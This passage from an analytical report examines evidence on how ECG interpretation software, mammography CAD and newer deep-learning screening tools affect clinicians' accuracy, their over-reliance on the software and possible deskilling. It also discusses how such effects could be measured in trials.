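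The Swedish researchers selected only ECGs on which the software had named atrial fibrillation, so their study also could not find patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed. Misses may be common for other conditions. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached the hospital. Half of the patients were having a type of heart attack that usually needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. The software recognized 58 of the 100 heart attacks and raised no false alarms among the other 100 patients.

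When the software missed a heart attack, its most common outputs were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". These messages leave the diagnosis open, so they may mislead doctors less than a confident statement that the ECG is normal. However, the test measured only the software, not how paramedics or doctors responded to it.

### What physicians change, and what an edit means

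In the largest recent record of how physicians handle computer statements, from Cedars-Sinai, physicians edited 31.3% of the ECG reports. Chiu and colleagues tracked 69 medical terms to see what the physicians had changed.

Physicians often removed the computer's diagnoses of heart damage. They deleted "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the reports that contained it and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%. They deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" 90.3% of the time. Tsai's figures suggest that this statement would need to be right 36% of the time to do more good than harm. If most of the pacemaker deletions were justified, it was right far less often than that.

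The term physicians added most often, to 2,565 reports, was "prolonged QT interval", which means that the heart's electrical recovery after each beat takes too long. They also often noted pacemakers that the software had not reported, and the number of reports with the term "electronic ventricular pacemaker" rose from 446 to 2,036.

Even so, the editing rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the software or of the final reports. Two kinds of edit contribute to it:

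Editing rate = (share of reports that are wrong × share of those edited) + (share that are right × share of those edited)

The same editing rate can leave very different numbers of software errors in the final reports. Suppose the software was wrong on 20% of ECGs, and physicians corrected every error but also changed the wording of 14% of the correct reports. They would have edited about 31% of all reports, and no software errors would remain. Now suppose the software was wrong on 39% of ECGs, as in the Polish study, and physicians corrected 53% of the errors, as in Sweden, and changed the wording of 17% of the correct reports. They would again have edited about 31% of all reports, but 18% of the final reports would still contain a software error.

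The formula also assumes that every edit to a wrong report fixes it and every edit to a correct report is harmless. But a physician might replace one wrong diagnosis with another or delete a correct one.

Physicians' edits to ischemia and infarct terms are hard to interpret. They deleted these terms 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The software may have reported these conditions too often and missed few of them. But physicians may also find it easier to reject a stated diagnosis than to notice a missing one. In that case, the small number of additions would partly reflect errors of omission, which an editing record doesn't capture.

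Editing rates had no simple relationship with experience either. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues suggested that more experienced physicians may scrutinize reports more closely or be more confident in overriding the software. The lower rate among the most senior physicians doesn't fit that explanation well, and editing rates don't measure how accurate each group's reports were.

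Chiu's team suggested that better software was one reason physicians edited a smaller share of reports over the years, but it can't fully explain the fall. In 2015–16, version 22 of the program produced 88% of reports, and physicians edited 47.6% of all reports. In 2019–20 they edited only 21.7%, although version 22 still produced 65% and the newer version 23 only 14%. Even if physicians had left every version 23 report unchanged, they would have edited only about 25% of reports from older versions, about half the 2015–16 rate.

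Physicians may have become more willing to accept the software's wording, or different physicians may have reviewed the reports. The researchers could not account for staff turnover, and eight physicians supplied half of the reports. The researchers also excluded physicians who edited extremely often, such as those who changed more than 95% of their reports.

Experts would have to reread a random sample of the ECGs, without seeing the computer statement or the physician's version, to measure the accuracy of the final reports. Other physicians of similar skill would also have to read the same ECGs unaided to measure the software's influence. An accurate final report would still not prove that the patient received the right treatment, because the treating doctor might have acted on the printout before anyone corrected it.

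## How the order and form of the advice change its effect

The same software output can affect a reading differently depending on when and how the reader sees it. The output can appear from the start, as it usually does on ECG machines, or only after the reader has done a first reading alone, as the rules for CAD require. The software can also give results only for spots the reader asks about, or list several possible diagnoses instead of one. Researchers have tested these arrangements in small laboratory experiments, many of them with students rather than clinicians.

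### Prompts on the screen from the start

A prompt visible from the start can draw the reader's eye before they have searched the image. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* described a study in which readers using CAD focused on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, measured the harm this does when cancers are rare. Their participants had no medical training. The researchers pasted an image of a cancer onto real mammograms of healthy women, taught the participants to recognize it, and asked them to press one key if it was present and another if it was absent. Twenty-four participants saw red boxes as prompts. Of every 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. Another 24 participants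 saw no prompts.

| Cancers | Missed when 2% of images had cancer | Missed when 50% had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Group without CAD | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| With CAD, correctly marked | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| With CAD, only the wrong area marked | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| With CAD, unmarked | 25.8% | 1.7% |

When cancers were rare, participants with CAD missed the cancers it left unmarked about two and a half times as often as participants without CAD missed cancers overall. Even counting the cancers that CAD marked correctly, the group with CAD missed about 11.5% of all cancers in this condition, slightly more than the group without it. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people, and the group with CAD judged 5,000 images in this condition instead of 1,000, so fatigue may have added to its misses.

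The last column suggests that test sets enriched with cancers could hide much of the harm from missing prompts. But the rarity of masses mattered less in a later experiment in the same paper, where participants looked for several kinds of mass, as radiologists do. They missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers when masses were rare and 13.5% when masses were common.

The task was also much easier than reading a mammogram. The pasted cancers were obvious once a participant looked at them, and in the first CAD experiment most answers took about a second. Kunar's team assumes that experts and novices search images in much the same way. If so, radiologists may be affected in the same direction, but the experiment can't show by how much.

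### Prompts revealed after a first look

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested whether hiding the boxes at first would help. Twenty people from a university volunteer pool, with an average age of 19 and no training in reading mammograms, judged 1,000 images in each of two conditions. In one, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, participants answered first, then saw any box and could change their answer. One image in ten had a cancer pasted into it.

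Participants missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the computer's boxes from the start and 21% when they saw them later, with no significant change in false alarms. The whole benefit came from cancers where the box marked the wrong area. Delaying the boxes made no significant difference for unmarked cancers, and it raised the miss rate for correctly marked ones from 6% to 11%.

Kunar suggested that participants who saw a misplaced box late took it as a sign that the computer had noticed something they had missed, and changed their answer to "cancer". That answer would have been right for the wrong reason. The experiment couldn't detect this because participants never pointed to the cancer. But if they trusted late boxes that much, they should also have raised more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and they didn't. It seems more likely that they found the cancer before a box could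 distract them and then kept their first answer. As Kunar proposed, sticking to a first answer would also explain why they missed more of the correctly marked cancers.

The better order therefore depends on how accurate the software is. Revealing the boxes later lowered detection of correctly marked cancers by 5 percentage points. The overall averages imply that it raised detection of the rest by roughly 15 to 28 points, depending on whether those averages count the three groups of cancers equally or by number. The two orders would then lead to the same number of misses if the software correctly marked between 75% and 85% of cancers. Above that, showing the boxes from the start would lead to fewer misses. At the marking rates of 76% and 90% reported from American practices, neither order is clearly better. The threshold would probably be different for radiologists anyway.

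There is also some evidence that readers search less carefully at first when they know prompts will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, had 52 non-experts search artificial images for clusters of calcifications and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. Before the prompts appeared, participants looked at significantly less of the image than they did when no prompts would follow. With CAD, they found more of the clusters it marked and about as many of the unmarked ones as without it. The less thorough first search did no detectable harm in this experiment, though it could matter more for subtle cancers.

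Kunar took the better results with hidden boxes as evidence against this worry. But that experiment compared two ways of using CAD and had no unaided condition, so the first look could have been better than a search with boxes on the screen and still less thorough than an ordinary unaided search.

Alberdi and colleagues proposed telling readers how much weight to give a missing prompt. Experiments on telling people how accurate the software is have had mixed results. *The message matters*, a study of how to word CAD messages, cites earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that CAD was less accurate. But when Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people online for *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, telling participants the software's accuracy did not reduce misses. It increased false alarms when the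 software correctly marked 33% or 67% of cancers, and had no effect on false alarms when the software marked 83%.

### Output only where the reader asks

A more radical design hides every mark until the reader clicks on a suspicious place. The marks then can't distract the reader during the search, and the reader never sees false marks in areas that look normal. But the software also can't reveal a cancer the reader has overlooked. The design is based on the assumption that most missed cancers are ones the reader saw but misjudged.

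*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) tested such a system with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. They read 120 Dutch cases with and without it. Forty contained a cancer that the original screening had missed but that was visible in hindsight. When a reader clicked on a place the software had marked, it showed an outline and a score for how likely the area was to be malignant.

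Readers also gave each of their own findings a suspicion score. The researchers varied the score needed for recall, so that readers would recall between zero and 10% of the healthy women, and averaged sensitivity over that range. This prevented readers from improving their result just by recalling more women. Mean sensitivity rose significantly, from 25.1% without CAD to 34.8% with it (p = 0.012). Reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds per case without CAD and 85.9 with it.

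Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, whose mean sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists' mean rose only from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. The researchers also calculated the sensitivity that would have resulted from using a formula to combine each reader's unaided scores with the software's. It would have been 32.7% for the radiologists overall and 37.0% for the one whose sensitivity fell. That radiologist apparently got useful information from the software but gave it the wrong weight. Because it included only four radiologists, the experiment is much better evidence for the design in general than for its value to specialists.

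On average, readers clicked on all but 5 of the 41 correct marks. This supports the idea that they saw most of the cancers but had trouble judging them. However, the readers knew roughly how many cases were abnormal, and the researchers had told them to mark at least one finding on almost every case. A radiologist screening mostly healthy women would probably inspect fewer places and overlook a larger share of the cancers.

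A later Dutch experiment directly compared ordinary prompts with a system that readers could click on. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reported that nine radiologists and three residents, who read 200 cases both ways, did better with the clickable system, and that prompts had no major effect. However, the clickable system also displayed a suspicion score and the ordinary prompts did not, so some or all of the advantage could have come from the score.

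*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) tested whether showing the software's findings only after a click affects how often people miss unmarked targets. The task was further from medicine, since participants searched for a letter T among similar shapes. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students who used ordinary marks were more likely to miss targets that the software had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained a target. Another 31 people saw the software's finding only after clicking on a place, and its misses did not affect them. The study compared each design with no CAD, but did not compare the two designs with each other.

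People may also not ask for help when they need it. In another experiment, Kunar let participants choose, after a first answer, whether to see the boxes for the whole image. They asked on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. Making the advice optional spared them some of the software's mistakes, and false alarms fell to 17%, from 30% when the boxes appeared automatically. But they also lost much of the software's help, and missed 32% of the cancers instead of 26%.

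### A mark, a written diagnosis or a list

For ECGs, the software can mark part of the tracing, as CAD does on a mammogram, or write out a diagnosis. *Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) tested both forms of advice with 23 physicians at a German university hospital, who each read nine ECGs. Average accuracy was 56% with the ECG alone, 66% with the relevant segments marked and 80% with a written diagnosis. Only the difference between the written diagnosis and the ECG alone was statistically significant.

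Eye tracking showed that the physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant segments when these were marked, compared with 31% on the plain ECG and 32% with the written diagnosis. The written diagnosis improved their answers without changing how much they looked at the evidence for it. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and 14 of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis.

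The advice in this experiment was always correct, although the researchers had told the physicians that the software was imperfect. The results therefore show how much each format can help, but not how much harm it does when the software is wrong. If physicians accept a written diagnosis without looking longer at the relevant segments, a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than a misplaced mark.

Offering several diagnoses can limit that damage. In one round of their Czech experiment, Novotny and colleagues gave the 30 fellows four suggested diagnoses for each of the 100 ECGs, and exactly one of the four was right. The odds of a correct reading were 4.43 times as high with the list as with a single wrong suggestion. A fellow who reads 60% of ECGs correctly without help would read about 83% correctly with the list, compared with 92% with a single right suggestion and 52% with a single wrong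 one.

On these figures, a single suggestion would do as well as the list if it were right about 77% of the time. Shah and Rubin's results suggest that ECG software is right more often than that on routine tracings but less often on abnormal rhythms, so a list might help most with abnormal ECGs.

But the experiment made the list look more useful than it would be in practice. The list always contained the right answer, and the fellows only had to choose from it, whereas without suggestions they had to write their own diagnosis. A fellow who knew 60% of the answers and could rule out two of the four options on each of the rest would get about 80% right by guessing between the remaining two. The fellows also always saw the list last, on their third reading of the ECGs, though they had received no feedback.

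The researchers thought the list worked by keeping fellows from fixing on one answer and making them think more carefully. In support, they said that confidence matched accuracy better with the list. This is little evidence of more careful thinking, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose only from 0.21 without suggestions to 0.23 with the list among cardiology fellows, and fell from 0.21 to 0.18 among the others.

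In *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (2017), Cairns, Bond and colleagues tested a list of suggested diagnoses that could leave out the right answer. Their interface led readers through the ECG step by step and asked them to record what they saw. It then suggested every diagnosis for which those observations met at least half the criteria. The 49 participants included junior doctors, students and conference delegates. Each was supposed to read five ECGs in the usual way and five with the interface.

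Accuracy was 42.6% with the usual method and 51.4% with the interface, a gain of 8.7 percentage points that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.19). Readings with the interface took about six times as long, more than ten minutes per ECG, although readers got faster with practice. They completed 215 readings the usual way but only 160 with the interface. If the less able or less patient readers gave up on the interface, the true gain would be smaller.

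The suggestions themselves may have contributed little. In the 139 readings with a list of one to twelve suggested diagnoses, the list included the right one only 53 times (38%). The researchers also noted that accuracy was no better than in an earlier study of the same interface without suggestions, though that study had different participants. If the interface did help, making readers examine the ECG systematically may have mattered more than the list.

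### Whether a better display preserves skill

Some of these designs reduced the errors people made while using the aid, but none of the experiments tested whether the designs preserve unaided skill. They could differ in this respect. A radiologist who must reach a decision before seeing any prompts still practices the whole task, provided they take the first reading seriously. If marks appear only when the radiologist clicks, they still search the image alone but get help judging what is there. A physician who chooses from a list practices recognizing the right diagnosis but gets less practice coming up with it.

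Novotny's experiment came closest to testing for deskilling, because only half of the fellows had seen the single suggestions before their unaided round. Comparing the two halves could show whether the suggestions had a short-term effect on unaided reading, but reading 100 ECGs with suggestions is far too little to cause deskilling.

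## Whether years of use changed what clinicians can do unaided

A search found no study that tested ECG readers without computer readings both before they began using them and after years of use. The main mammography studies did not make that comparison for computer-aided detection (CAD) either. Taylor's and Taplin's teams tested readers over weeks or months, and Fenton's and Lehman's teams compared readings made with CAD to readings made without it.

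Writers on medical AI have nevertheless cited two experiments on the older aids as evidence that computers erode doctors' skills.

### How two short experiments became evidence of deskilling

In *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a two-page opinion article in JAMA, Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) warned that doctors may rely on software because it is convenient. In the long term, they argued, this can lead to deskilling and weaken doctors' ability to form their own opinions. They gave two examples: sensitivity fell by 14% when the more discriminating mammogram readers saw challenging images marked by CAD, and residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when ECGs carried wrong computer diagnoses.

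Neither Povyakalo's team nor Tsai's followed readers over a period of use. Both compared readings made with the software's output in view to readings made without it. These comparisons don't show whether use changed readers' unaided skill, because a resident who copies a wrong diagnosis from the printout may still read the next ECG correctly without one.

The examples are also weaker than the article suggests. The loss in mammography involved six of the 50 readers and 15 difficult cancers, and CAD had correctly marked at most eight of those cancers. The fall in the residents' accuracy was not statistically significant, and their accuracy across all findings rose with the computer statements, which the article does not mention.

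Cabitza and colleagues define deskilling as a reduction in "the level of skill required to complete a task" when software does part of it. This describes a change in the job rather than in the person doing it. A calculator immediately lowers the skill needed for long division, even if its user can still do it by hand. Cabitza and colleagues then make a claim about doctors' own ability that neither the definition nor the examples support.

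A kinder reading is that the experiments were meant to illustrate overreliance, which the authors expected to cause deskilling later. They do illustrate overreliance, but the claim that relying on a printout leaves clinicians unable to manage without one needs separate evidence. The article's only source for that claim was a 2011 study by Hoff. Raamana pointed out in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?* that Hoff had interviewed 78 American primary care physicians about electronic medical records and electronic clinical guidelines. Those physicians felt that they were losing skills, partly through their own choices and partly through pressure at work, but interviews can't show whether anyone's diagnoses had become less accurate.

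Raamana also argued that calculators have made people slower at multiplication without making them forget how to do it. That is a large concession, because a radiologist who had lost only a little speed and a few tricks would still know how to read a mammogram but might miss several more cancers in every hundred.

McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues replied to the JAMA article two months later in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017). All four worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb or the research firm Evidera. They noted that most of the mammogram readers had improved on easier cancers and that the ECG software had raised accuracy overall. The CAD system was old, and they cited evidence that an updated version of one commercial system detected more cancers. They thought the experienced readers' worse results showed a need for better training.

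These are fair objections to the claim that the aids made doctors less accurate, but they don't address deskilling. With better software, readers would be misled less often, but they might also stop searching for themselves, and their unaided skill could then fall faster than with poor software. Three referees from University College London, whose report appears with the reply, called deskilling a separate issue from the algorithm's accuracy. They said that McDonald's team had not explained how to avert it or whether it might be acceptable in return for an overall benefit.

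Cabitza later co-wrote a more careful account, *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), which defines deskilling as the loss of skills a person already has. It uses a separate term, "upskilling inhibition", for what happens when trainees never develop a skill because software leaves them too few chances to practice it. Of the 22 papers in its systematic review, six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces, including the 2017 article. Natali and colleagues judged that conclusive evidence was limited and that most accounts were speculative or scattered across disciplines, and they called for studies that follow clinicians over time.

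Their search could easily have missed a relevant study of the older aids. It only matched papers that used a phrase such as "deskilling" or "skills decline" and another such as "artificial intelligence" or "decision support". A paper that tested ECG readers twice and described the results only as "interpretation accuracy" might have been left out.

Twenty-two years after Tsai published the result, the review also repeats a misreading of it as a case study of deskilling, which it takes from a 2019 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Tsai's experiment did not measure skill over time, and the eight-point fall could have been due to chance.

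Natali and colleagues also noticed that some authors treat overreliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its result. Both could be true, since a doctor who relies on software gets less practice, and a doctor with less skill has more reason to rely on it. So finding that heavy users of an aid read poorly without it would not show which came first.

### Radiologists who worked with and without CAD

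No direct test is available, so the most useful mammography evidence comes from the study by Lehman and colleagues, in which 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity without CAD was 89.6%, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study. If using CAD had badly damaged their skill, their unaided sensitivity should have been lower than the overall figure.

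The 107 CAD users made about 35% of the unaided readings behind the 87.3%, so a better comparison is with the 82 radiologists in the study who never used CAD. If cancers were equally common in both groups' unaided readings, the sensitivity of the 82 would be about 86%, which is 3.6 percentage points below the CAD users' unaided sensitivity.

That difference is based on roughly 640 cancers. Allowing only for chance, the CAD users' true unaided sensitivity could have been anywhere from 2 points lower than the other group's to 9 points higher. They are therefore unlikely to have been much worse than the other group, but this doesn't show how CAD affected their skill, because they may have been better readers from the start. If they would have reached 93% had they never used the software, they had lost more than three points and still scored higher than the other group.

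Some of the 107 radiologists may have read without CAD only before their clinic bought it. Those readings would measure their skill before adoption (U0) and could not reveal any later loss. Researchers with the original records could separate each radiologist's unaided readings from before and after they started using CAD. But all 107 radiologists' unaided readings together included only about 226 cancers. Even if these were split equally between the two periods, a change in sensitivity of less than about eight percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

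Radiologists who sometimes read without CAD stay in practice, so studying them is a poor way to detect skills lost through disuse. The 82 radiologists who always used CAD were at greater risk of losing skills, but the study has no unaided readings from them.

Even among those 82, the amount of practice lost depends on whether they read each mammogram properly before looking at the prompts. The clinic studies did not record this, so years of CAD use are a poor measure of lost practice.

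### Low scores on ECG tests

ECG software is a more plausible cause of skill loss than CAD, because the physician usually sees a proposed diagnosis before reading the ECG. Physicians in Hillson's experiment and cardiologists in Brailer's spent about a quarter less time on each ECG when they had the computer's report, which may mean they got less practice at interpreting ECGs themselves.

Physicians also read ECGs rather badly on their own. In David Cook and colleagues' 2020 review of 78 studies, even cardiologists and cardiology fellows averaged only 75% accuracy. That alone doesn't show that decades of computer readings weakened their skills.

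The pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that using the software eroded clinicians' skill. Students scored lowest, at 42%, but they had never acquired the skill, so their low scores can't reflect its loss. Practicing physicians, who have generally had more years of exposure to the software, scored 69%. These scores don't rule out harm from the software, because physicians also gain training and experience over those years and might have scored higher without it. Scores improved with training, but median accuracy afterward was still only 67%, as NEJM Clinician reported.

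*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, the 2003 review by Salerno and colleagues, gives other reasons for caution. Physicians of all specialties and levels of training often made errors when judged against expert readers, but cardiologists also disagreed substantially with one another, so a low score may partly reflect which experts supplied the reference readings. Salerno and colleagues also found no evidence-based minimum number of ECGs a physician must read to gain or keep competence. Deskilling presumably begins when practice falls below some level. If that level is unknown, it is impossible to tell whether a physician who lets the software handle routine tracings has fallen below it.

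Tests of ECG interpretation are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of skill. Cook, Oh and Pusic (2022), in *Assessments of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skill*, examined 85 studies and found that the median test contained ten ECGs. A physician who can read 70% of all ECGs correctly would, by chance, score 50% or lower on about one such test in seven and 90% or higher on about one in seven. Averaging over many physicians removes most of this noise, but not the differences between tests. Researchers chose straightforward or single-diagnosis ECGs in 25 of the studies and complex cases in five. A comparison of average scores from before and after computer readings became common might therefore reflect differences between the tests more than changes in the physicians' skill. Only 13 of the 85 studies included practicing physicians, who have had the longest exposure to computer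 readings.

Boltri, Hash and Vogel (2003), in *Are Family Practice Residents able to Interpret Electrocardiograms?*, gave a 15-ECG examination to 52 residents at five American training programs at the start of the academic year. At the end of the year, the researchers retested only the residents in their own program and found no difference in average scores.

A year of training with no measurable progress could reflect upskilling inhibition, weak teaching, too few ECGs to practice on, or a short test given to a small group. Boltri's team was studying the training and had no comparison group that learned without computer statements, so the result can't separate these explanations.

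A more recent experiment, by Kashou and colleagues, has a similar limit. Primary care physicians' accuracy rose by 12.9% when they saw the computer's interpretation. By 2023 many of them had probably worked with such software for years, so this rise is roughly the reliance effect in experienced users (A minus U1). It could have occurred because their own skill had declined or because the software had always been more accurate than they were.

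Clinicians can work beside the software for years without relying on it. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a 2025 interview study, most clinicians distrusted the ECG software they used. Several said that teachers or colleagues had told them to ignore it, and one had learned in medical school to calculate everything independently. Clinicians who follow that advice lose hardly any practice at reading ECGs. But people don't always read ECGs the way they say they do, and residents in Tsai's study agreed with wrong computer statements about twice as often as they made the same mistakes unaided.

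### The hope that the printout would teach

Some early users expected computer ECG readings to improve physicians' own skills rather than erode them. In *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) listed better interpretation by physicians among the possible long-term benefits. This is reasonable, since a physician who reads dozens of ECGs a month with a second opinion attached might learn criteria, notice repeated mistakes and gradually need the second opinion less.

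In one study, two primary care physicians and two ECG experts read 115 ECGs from a Florida hospital without the computer's interpretations. After finishing all 115, they went through them again with the interpretations attached and could revise their first answers. The primary care physicians changed something on 45% of their readings. Half of their changes brought them closer to the experts, 17% took them further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Nine in ten changes brought them closer to the computer. The study did not test whether years of using computer readings changed how well clinicians read ECGs unaided.

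This is good evidence that the physicians used the printout, and some evidence that it improved their answers. Testing whether they also learned from it would have required a third round, with new ECGs and no computer interpretations. If they had then read better than in the first round, and better than others who had spent the same time practicing without the computer, that would have shown that they learned from the printout.

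The same paper also gives a reason to expect deskilling. Its authors thought that physicians familiar with the system might trust it enough to leave it the "tedious task" of working out rates, axes and intervals. This would save time, but making those measurements is part of the skill of reading ECGs. In a comment printed after the article, Paul Young, a physician in Kentucky, warned of serious errors if users came to depend on the computer's interpretation alone. He thought it imprudent for anyone without independent training and practice in reading ECGs to do so.

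Readers probably learn more from software if it shows the reasons for its answers. Hugo Schnack and Zimbo Boudewijns, who also refereed the reply by McDonald and colleagues, suggested that less experienced doctors could gain expertise by reviewing a computer's predictions if they could see how it had reached them. A diagnosis alone shows little of this reasoning. In Grundgeiger's eye-tracking experiment, physicians gave better answers with a written diagnosis but spent no more time looking at the part of the ECG that supported it. Unless someone checks the computer's statements, learners also can't tell which are correct, and they may learn its mistakes too.

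CAD has a similar weakness as a way to learn. A prompt on an overlooked cancer could be a memorable lesson, but a reader must dismiss thousands of false prompts for each extra cancer found. The reader also finds out whether a prompt was right only if the woman has further tests or later develops cancer.

Even material designed to teach may not improve skills quickly. In *The influence of prompts on final year medical students' learning process*, Berndt, Thomas and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 100 students in Munich to four groups that worked through ECG cases on a computer. The prompts were teaching questions, not CAD marks. One group had to justify its answers, one had to analyze its errors, one did both and one did neither. After up to four hours on four cases, the groups did about equally well on a test of ECG knowledge.

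The experiment lasted one day, so it did not test what years of questions might achieve. But it weakens the assumption that readers will automatically learn from a printout, which does not require them to explain anything.

### A comparison that would isolate the change in skill

A good test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the aid for several years and measure everyone's unaided accuracy at the start and the end. The effect on skill would be the change in the group with the aid minus the change in the group without it. This can reveal a loss that a simple before-and-after study would miss. Suppose, in an invented example, that residents who train with computer ECG readings improve from 45% to 60%, while residents who train without them improve from 45% to 64%. Both groups improve, but the readings reduce the first group's gain by four points. Among experienced physicians,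 the same effect could be a fall from 70% to 66% with the readings, while the comparison group stays at 70%. Only the physicians would have lost a skill they once had, but the residents and physicians who used the readings would all be less able to work alone than they would otherwise have been.

Such a trial would be practical in ECG training, because ECG machines can print tracings without an interpretation. One group of residents could see the computer's interpretations as usual, while the other read tracings without them. A supervising physician would still see the computer's interpretation for every patient, so it would remain available for patient care.

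The test would have to be longer than most existing ones. Suppose residents read about 60% of ECGs correctly, and their true improvement varies with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. With 40 ECGs in each test, the trial would need roughly 120 residents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect on skill. With the usual ten ECGs, it would need about 350 per group. The first and last tests should use different ECGs of equal difficulty, so that residents can't improve by remembering the answers.

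A mammography trial could randomly assign clinics that are about to adopt the software. It would need test sets enriched with cancers, because a radiologist who reads 4,000 screening mammograms a year sees only about 20 cancers, too few to reveal a change of a few percentage points. In both trials, the organizers should tell readers before each unaided test that no computer output will follow. Otherwise, readers who search less thoroughly because they are used to getting prompts could be mistaken for readers who have lost the ability to search.

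Testing the readers again after a month of unaided work would show how quickly any lost accuracy returns. A hospital that plans to stop using an aid could give its readers time to practice first, but if the software fails for an afternoon, they have to rely on the skill they have that day.

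## What the older evidence predicts for deep-learning aids

The evidence on CAD and computer ECG readings supports four predictions about clinicians who work with deep-learning software:

1. Readers will miss more of the abnormalities that the software misses.
2. Experience will weaken the influence of wrong advice but will not remove it.
3. A good average result can hide losses for some readers and some kinds of case.
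4. Accuracy measured with the software running will not show how well the same people work without it.

Recent studies, most of them in mammography and colonoscopy, provide evidence on all four. Much of the evidence about wrong advice on ECGs still comes from older programs and from statements that researchers deliberately made wrong.

### How the new software differs from CAD

CAD marked so many harmless areas that a prompt was weak evidence of cancer. Many newer programs also score how suspicious a mammogram or a marked area is. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) tested one such program on 13,896 screening mammograms, including 1,254 from women with breast cancer. The program gave its top score, 10, to 80% of the mammograms from women with cancer and about 9% of the others.

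Suppose again that a clinic screens 20,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, and that CAD leaves 10 of those 100 mammograms blank.

| Software's output | Women who have cancer |
|---|---|
| CAD, at least one prompt | 1 in 140 |
| CAD, no prompts | 1 in 720 |
| Norwegian study's AI, score of 10 | 1 in 24 |
| Norwegian study's AI, score of 1 to 9 | 1 in 900 |

The comparison is rough because the two programs examined different cancers. But a top score raises a woman's estimated risk of cancer about eightfold, while a CAD prompt raised it by about 40%, so readers have much better reason to act on the new software's alarms. Its low scores are less reassuring than the last row suggests, because it scored 60% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative reading) below 10.

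Some programs working alone now do about as well as a radiologist. When the Norwegian researchers set the threshold so that the software cleared as many healthy women as the first reader did, the software caught 68.3% of the cancers, compared with 68.6% for the reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers 115,973 women at five screening services. The software alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, but it would have recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%).

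An American comparison was less favorable. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers and recalled 7.2% of women, while a program's "elevated risk" category contained 74.4% of the cancers and 14.0% of the women. Adding the program's intermediate category raised sensitivity to 94.0% but would have recalled 41.8% of women. False alarms are still a problem if a clinic wants the software to catch nearly all cancers.

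CAD also did not change how many radiologists read each mammogram. In a recent Swedish trial, by contrast, the software sent mammograms with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. A mammogram that shows cancer but gets a low score therefore has one reader instead of two, and the score may reassure that reader. Cancer is also rarer than usual among the mammograms sent to a single reader, and Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rarer.

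Another arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI's result could still influence the meeting, but the lack of an AI flag could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion during the first reading.

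### Cancers the software misses

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The program missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, a far larger drop than the 7 points in Taplin's experiment with CAD.

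Part of the drop may have occurred because readers were less willing to recall anyone in the second round. The program had also wrongly marked 14 healthy women, and readers who simply followed it should have recalled more of them. The readers recalled fewer, and their median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. Subtracting that 18-point shift would leave a loss of about 14 points on the missed cancers.

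But the scores may have persuaded readers that the marked areas were harmless, in which case the shift was also an effect of the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone read without AI first.

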